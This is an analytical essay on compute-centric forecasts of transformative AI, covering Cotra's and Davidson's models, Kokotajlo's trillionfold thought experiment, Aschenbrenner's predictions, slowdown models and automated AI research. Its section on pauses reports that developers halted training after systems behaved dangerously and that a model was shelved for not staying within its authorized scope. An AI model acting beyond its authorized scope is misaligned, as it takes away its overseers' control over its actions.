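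Alexander also thinks experience has ruled out the shortest horizon. Models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and METR has measured time horizons of many hours, yet AGI hasn't arrived. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of thinking that goes into each training example, while METR's is the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. If a model that learned mostly by predicting one token at a time can now finish a task that takes a person several hours, that is evidence that short examples can teach longer work, which would support a lower training requirement. Developers have since added RL on longer tasks, though, so nobody can say how much of this ability came from the short examples.

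*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, makes the more basic criticism that forecasters have assumed the link between brain-level compute and AGI without demonstrating it. It adds that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's or Davidson's model or tried hard to break it. The review isn't entirely reliable on details. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which people then checked, and it wrongly describes Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level to superhuman AI, rather than from 20 to 100 percent automation. Still, its criticism of the assumed link applies to every version of these models, including those with corrected growth rates.

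### The untested requirement

Alexander is impressed that correcting one or two inputs to a 2020 model would have produced a forecast close to today's. He is right that Cotra identified the quantities to watch. In 2020 many people would have denied that developers would multiply their compute so quickly, or that AI would improve steadily as a result.

Agreement with today's forecasts is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because many of the people making those forecasts have read Cotra and Davidson, and some have used their models. The data on compute growth also don't show how much compute AGI requires. A model that assumes AGI requires 10³³ FLOP and one that assumes 10³⁹ could have made the same accurate predictions about training runs from 2020 to 2026.

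Faster growth makes the date less sensitive to the requirement. At 3.6-fold growth a year, six OOMs of uncertainty in the requirement add 11 years of uncertainty to the date, and at 10.7-fold they add only six. This supports Alexander's argument, but only while growth stays that fast. If it slows in 2028, as in the table, the same six OOMs add ten years.

Forecasters can use evidence about partial automation to test the requirement before anyone reaches it. With Davidson's default settings, AI can't automate any cognitive tasks until effective compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP. At 10.7-fold annual growth, developers were still about two orders of magnitude short of that level in 2024 and reached it only in late 2026. If the systems of 2024 could already automate even 1 percent of AI research, the default requirement is too high, the gap is too narrow, or effective compute has grown faster than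 10.7-fold a year. A forecaster therefore can't correct the growth rate and leave the other inputs alone. Davidson followed this principle in his simulations, redrawing most of the settings whenever they implied that existing AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of research.

This test is hard to apply because nobody measures what share of tasks AI could readily automate. Revenue is a poor substitute because customers may pay much less than the work is worth, and many firms haven't yet tried to automate tasks that AI could do. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in August 2026, about 0.2 percent of the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for labor each year.

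A larger threshold would be easier to check. Davidson's default settings put 20 percent automation at 10³² FLOP, which developers would reach in late 2028 at 10.7-fold growth. He estimates that AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. If AI trained with that much compute could readily do only a few hundred billion dollars' worth of work, even in firms that have seriously tried to use it, his 20 percent threshold is too low. Whether the requirement for full automation should also rise would still depend on the size of the gap.

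## The assumptions behind an early date

Nobody has tested how much compute transformative AI would take, but many proponents of the compute-centric view still expect it within a few years. Their case depends on the growth of effective compute, which has been increasing about tenfold a year. Developers will have enough soon if the requirement is within what they reach this decade, but if it is higher, the wait could be long, because spending on compute can't keep growing at its present rate.

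### Why the next few years get so much of the probability

At the growth rates in Alexander's retrospective, the largest training runs reached the equivalent of about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods in late 2026. Suppose a forecaster thinks the compute requirement for transformative AI is equally likely to fall in any of the next 12 orders of magnitude, or about 8 percent for each. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute rises by 3.1 orders of magnitude in three years, and the chance of meeting the requirement by late 2029 is 26 percent. If compute growth then drops to 1.5-fold a year, the chance of meeting it in the following three years is 16 percent, or 8 percent if algorithmic progress slows in proportion.

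Aschenbrenner argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, in a section titled "It's this decade or bust", that developers can move from small budgets to enormous ones only once, and that each order of magnitude takes longer after that. A reader asked the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty. The group replied that it might become less certain about the date if progress disappoints, because the remaining probability would spread over later years, when compute and research staff grow more slowly.

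This explains why 2028 is a more likely year than 2038. It doesn't make an early date likely overall, since almost three quarters of the probability in the example falls after 2029. A forecaster who expects transformative AI this decade also needs a reason to think the requirement is in the nearer part of the range.

### Kokotajlo's trillionfold thought experiment

Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) tries to supply that reason. In the essay, computers magically become a trillion times faster in 2016, and researchers have five years to use them. A project that used 10²³ FLOP in reality, such as GPT-3, can now use 10³⁵, which is roughly the median requirement in Cotra's report. Kokotajlo suggests five things researchers might build:

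- OmegaStar, a game-playing agent the size of a human brain, which trains on 30,000 video games and on predicting text and video
- Amp(GPT-7), a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters whose copies work like a bureaucracy, splitting up tasks and checking the results
- Crystal Nights, a simulation of evolution that would have to be about a million times as efficient as the real process
- Skunkworks, a system that designs machines by simulating a thousand variants over a thousand generations
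- Neuromorph, a detailed brain simulation that starts from an imperfect scan and improves by trial and error

He put the chance that this would produce something transformative at 90 percent, or 99 percent if he ignored other people's doubts. Cotra's distribution implies about 50 percent. He estimated that someone who answers 80 percent and leaves the rest of Cotra's model unchanged should expect transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

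The essay's main contribution is to ask what a specific amount of compute could do. Whether more compute is enough has no useful answer until someone says how much more, and a figure such as 10³⁵ FLOP at least lets people see what they disagree about. The essay's five answers are weaker evidence. Nobody knew what a given number of reasoning steps would achieve, even a hundred million, and Kokotajlo himself later added that the scaling laws might break down before reaching that level. The language model would also need 10¹⁷ data points, about 200 times the number of tokens on the indexed web by Epoch AI's estimate, and the story magically provides faster computers but no extra data. Silver and Sutton describe agents that did well in simulated games but failed to carry over to open-ended problems, which is a reason to doubt OmegaStar.

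Some readers objected that the projects use the whole budget, so anyone convinced by the projects should put the requirement close to 10³⁵ FLOP and not much lower. Kokotajlo replied that someone who rules out higher requirements should take the probability they had given those and spread it over all the lower ones. That is correct if the person had no other reason to favor the top of the range.

Counting algorithmic progress, developers have since crossed more than half of the twelve OOMs and passed Kokotajlo's later median of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If that median and the 90 percent describe the same distribution, ruling out its lower half leaves an 80 percent chance that the requirement is below 10³⁵ FLOP. At the current pace, developers would reach that level in about five years, so his view still implies an early date, though with less confidence than before.

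### Aschenbrenner's forecast after two years

Aschenbrenner's chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* extrapolates from past trends. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, models went from putting together a few coherent sentences to passing high-school exams. He expected more compute, better algorithms and "unhobbling" to produce another jump of that size by the end of 2027, and thought it "strikingly plausible" that models would then do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

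Many of the inputs he forecast are now easy to check:

| Quantity | Aschenbrenner's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, mid-2025 | About 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from his half an OOM a year | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
| Largest training cluster, 2026 | About 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW | A data center with about 1.5 million; the largest site by power drew about 0.95 GW in September |
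| AI investment, 2026 | About $500 billion | About $725 billion planned by four companies, not all of it for AI |
| Annualized revenue of a leading company, mid-2026 | $100 billion | Above $65 billion at Anthropic and $40 billion at OpenAI |

This is an impressive record, especially since many people in 2024 thought progress had stalled. No single company reached the revenue he predicted, but the shortfall was small. The outcomes are weaker evidence for his conclusion, because they confirm how many OOMs developers would cross but not what models would be able to do afterward. He expected this jump to produce an automated researcher because the last one of its size had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a good high-school student. But models don't develop like children. By 2026 they could solve very hard mathematics problems and still couldn't do many ordinary office jobs.

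### What has to hold

Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP, about six orders of magnitude more than the training runs of late 2026. If compute grows 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold each year, developers gain 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and need about six years to get there. The table uses this as its baseline.

| Assumption | What fails if it is false | How far the date moves |
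|---|---|---|
| Known methods and gradual improvements suffice | More compute produces better versions of systems that still can't do the work | Compute no longer gives a date, which now depends on an invention |
| The requirement is within reach | Developers pass the forecast level and nothing transformative happens | One year for each extra OOM at the current pace, three years after a full slowdown |
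| Compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year | Training runs grow little faster than chips improve | From 6 years to 9, or to 18 if algorithms slow too |
| Data and training tasks keep up | Extra compute goes into repeated text and tasks the model has already mastered | From 6 years to 12 if each OOM brings half the gain |
| Algorithms keep improving threefold a year | Only physical compute adds OOMs | From 6 years to 11 if improvement stops |
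| Enough compute remains to run the systems | A capable system exists, but in too few copies to matter | 1 to 1.5 years for each tenfold shortage, if running costs fall five- to tenfold a year |
| Pauses, law and slow adoption don't hold back deployment | Companies can build the systems but don't train, release or use them | Up to the length of a pause; slow adoption could add decades |

The seven assumptions are not independent. High revenue pays for chips, data and researchers all at once, so the assumptions will tend to hold or fail together. Giving each an 80 percent chance and multiplying them, which yields 21 percent, would therefore understate the chance of an early date. Most failures would delay transformative AI instead of preventing it. Only the failure of the first assumption would remove compute as a basis for the date, and the growth trends provide the least evidence for that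 assumption.

The supply of compute for running AI systems gets less attention than the supply for training them. Generating a token takes about a third of the compute that training on one does, so in the time it took to pre-train a model, the same chips could generate at most about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. If a developer trained a model on 40 trillion tokens in 100 days, its chips could generate 1.2 trillion tokens a day, enough to do the work of 1.2 million professionals if a day's work takes a million tokens. This would be far more than any AI company's research staff but a tiny part of a world workforce of more than three billion. So the first systems able to do professional work could transform AI research well before they transformed the economy, unless each day's work took hundreds of times more tokens.

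### Six OOMs at three speeds

The earlier sections on supply gave reasons to expect slower compute growth from around 2028 or 2029. How much this delays the date depends on what happens to algorithms:

| Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | OOMs gained per year | Years for six OOMs | Years if the slowdown starts after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 1.03 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.65 | 9 | 7 |
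| 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 0.33 | 18 | 12 |

In the second row, algorithms keep improving at their historical rate. In the third, a shortage of compute for experiments slows algorithmic progress by the same proportion, which doubles the time in the fourth column. A forecaster who assumes that the historical rate will continue is therefore making a large claim about how research works.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive the proportional slowdown from two equations:

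Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is METR's 50 percent time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A·C is effective compute. The first equation means only that the horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better.

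The derivation then goes as follows:

1. By the first equation, the growth rate of Y equals γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A. Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent.
2. By the second, the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. It stays steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E.
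3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of the developer's research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate, g.
4. The growth rate of Y is therefore γ(1 + λ/β)·g.

Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at steady rates for years, which in this model implies that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. (These are continuous growth rates, so halving one doubles the doubling time.) Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Together, these imply that the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. In their data, the two grew at almost the same rate. If compute growth fell from 3.6-fold to 1.5-fold a year, a horizon that had been doubling every 7 months would double about every 22 months.

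The dated forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80 percent because more of the progress needed to get there falls in the years of slower growth.

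The experimental support is limited. Among models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but share a method, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened somewhat at the top. A version of the forecast that allows for flattening delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. The historical trends can't confirm the model's account of causes either, because staff and budgets grew along with compute.

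The forecast also started from a seven-month doubling time, but METR's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview imply more than two doublings in nine months. The projected dates are therefore probably too late, even if the estimate of a slowdown's proportional effect is right.

A more basic limitation is that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress in the second equation. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human staff and found that halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45 percent. But they explicitly assume there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more chips. This assumption is the main point of dispute for people who expect AI to take over AI research.

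### AI research as a way around the slowdown

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that a company going as fast as possible would gain about six OOMs of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automated its research. Aschenbrenner similarly expects automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five OOMs or more, into one year. Gaining six OOMs could therefore take either one year or eighteen.

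AI can speed up its own development without setting off a runaway process, however. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems keep speeding up progress even if developers add no more people or chips. Whitfill is one of the coauthors, and this model includes the AI labor that his earlier one left out. The acceleration occurs when the product of three quantities is greater than one:

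- the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They take the third from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (2.718). That is 15 points per order of magnitude, which fits the index's recent rise of about 15 points a year.

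Suppose an improvement makes algorithms 1 percent more efficient, which raises the index by 0.065 points. If each full point makes research 15 percent more productive, research effort rises by about 1 percent. That is enough to produce another 1 percent improvement, so the process sustains itself. If each point adds less than 15 percent, each improvement is smaller than the last.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear and possibly zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, an initial 1 percent improvement eventually grows to between 2 and 2.5 percent and then stops, so AI would more than double the effect of human research without starting a self-sustaining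 acceleration.

Other plausible numbers can easily reverse this conclusion. The 9 percent figure is an average, and if all of the fourfold gain came in the last 8 points, the recent figure is 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms, including those used after pre-training, improve tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below even the 9 percent average. Self-reports tend to be too high, however, and if the true gain was twofold, the average is only about 4 percent per point. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

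A year of fast AI progress wouldn't show whether that progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Research can become more productive for reasons other than feedback, and feedback can pass the critical level before anyone sees progress accelerate.

### What the laboratories measure

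Cunningham and colleagues collect the laboratories' own figures, which all suggest a growing contribution from AI. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of AI research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for 2025 Claude models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months.

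None of these figures measures research progress. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures growth in its use of its models, which started from a very low level. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The companies also have an interest in describing their products as powerful, but the direction of change is hard to dismiss.

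More AI labor might not help much if experiments are the bottleneck. In 2024 only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If a project takes two weeks of thinking and programming and two weeks of waiting for training runs, infinitely fast AI researchers would only halve the time. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments or run smaller ones, but small experiments are less useful for finding improvements that matter mainly at large scale. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labor can substitute for experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

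The historical evidence for a compute bottleneck has another possible explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of the chips they already had. Nobody has tested this, since compute has never stopped growing.

Progress might also speed up only in some areas. AI helps most where a computer can check the result quickly, such as in making code run faster. But if chips already run at 50 percent efficiency, that kind of work can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad abilities that matter for the economy. Six orders of magnitude of progress on checkable tasks wouldn't necessarily produce a system able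 to run a company.

### The AI Futures forecasts

The best-known forecast built on automated research is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows. The group's dates have since moved in both directions. According to Isshiki (2026) in the Japanese technology site @IT, its December 2025 model predicted an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's personal median was then late 2029, and he moved it to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

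*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to roughly 75 percent in July 2026.

These models still use a requirement in effective compute, but no longer derive it from brains or evolution. The original version extrapolated METR's time horizon to the level an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say this approach has huge weaknesses, because nobody knows what horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Their method assumes that the speedup minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. If AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast today and this gain of 0.5 doubled every six months,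 it would reach 4 in a year and a half, making programmers 5 times as fast. The speedup is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, but its early values are small and hard to measure, so a small error now can shift the date considerably.

In November 2026 the group's forecast moved sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In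 August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

If a speed-up of 1.7 lasted and applied to algorithms alone, it would turn threefold yearly progress into about 6.5-fold. Developers would then cross six OOMs in about six years even with compute growing only 1.5-fold a year, the same time as if compute growth had not slowed. But if a shortage of compute for experiments had already slowed algorithmic progress in proportion, the same speed-up would only cut the time from 18 years to 14. The November forecast relies on the speed-up continuing to grow.

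It also depends on one new estimate for one company, with a wide range. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion. The model's forecast moved from the early 2030s to 2027 within a year, which shows that the date is still very sensitive to the latest measurement. That doesn't necessarily make it a bad model, because METR's estimate would be important news if it is right.

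Forecasts from the laboratories fall in the same period. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 percent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company has an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might completely fail to reach it, according to the Romanian site HotNews.ro (2026). Experts surveyed by METR in August 2025 were more cautious, giving a median chance of 20 percent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave 8 percent.

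A date that depends on automated research departs from the claim that compute is what matters. Compute still limits automated researchers, because they need chips to run on and to do experiments. But once most growth in effective compute comes from algorithms that AI systems invent, forecasters can no longer get the date by projecting the supply of chips. They need to know how good AI is at research and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Automated researchers might also discover methods quite unlike today's, and transformative AI would then arrive early even though known methods did not suffice.

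### Pauses, opposition and slow adoption

The November forecast excludes a deliberate slowdown, but developers had already paused some of their work. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped deployment-focused RL training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said that month that it had paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

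At the current pace, a two-week pause loses at most 0.04 OOMs of growth. A longer pause would lose more, but a developer could recover part of the loss because chips keep arriving and can all be used when training resumes. The loss is harder to recover if the pause also covers experiments and AI research assistants. For forecasting, the reason for the pauses so far matters more than their length. Developers stopped because their systems behaved dangerously. Such behavior becomes more likely as systems get more capable, so further delays may cluster just before the forecast date.

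Delays can also come from outside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. They add that even small obstacles to releasing models would slow the revenue that pays for the next round of compute.

After release, customers still have to find uses for the systems. Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages, so a forecast for one doesn't apply to the others. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Those answers mostly concern systems that help workers, and firms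 might be much quicker to adopt systems that could replace workers. But transformative AI, by definition, has to change the world outside the laboratory, and factories, hospitals and courts can't reorganize as quickly as software companies.
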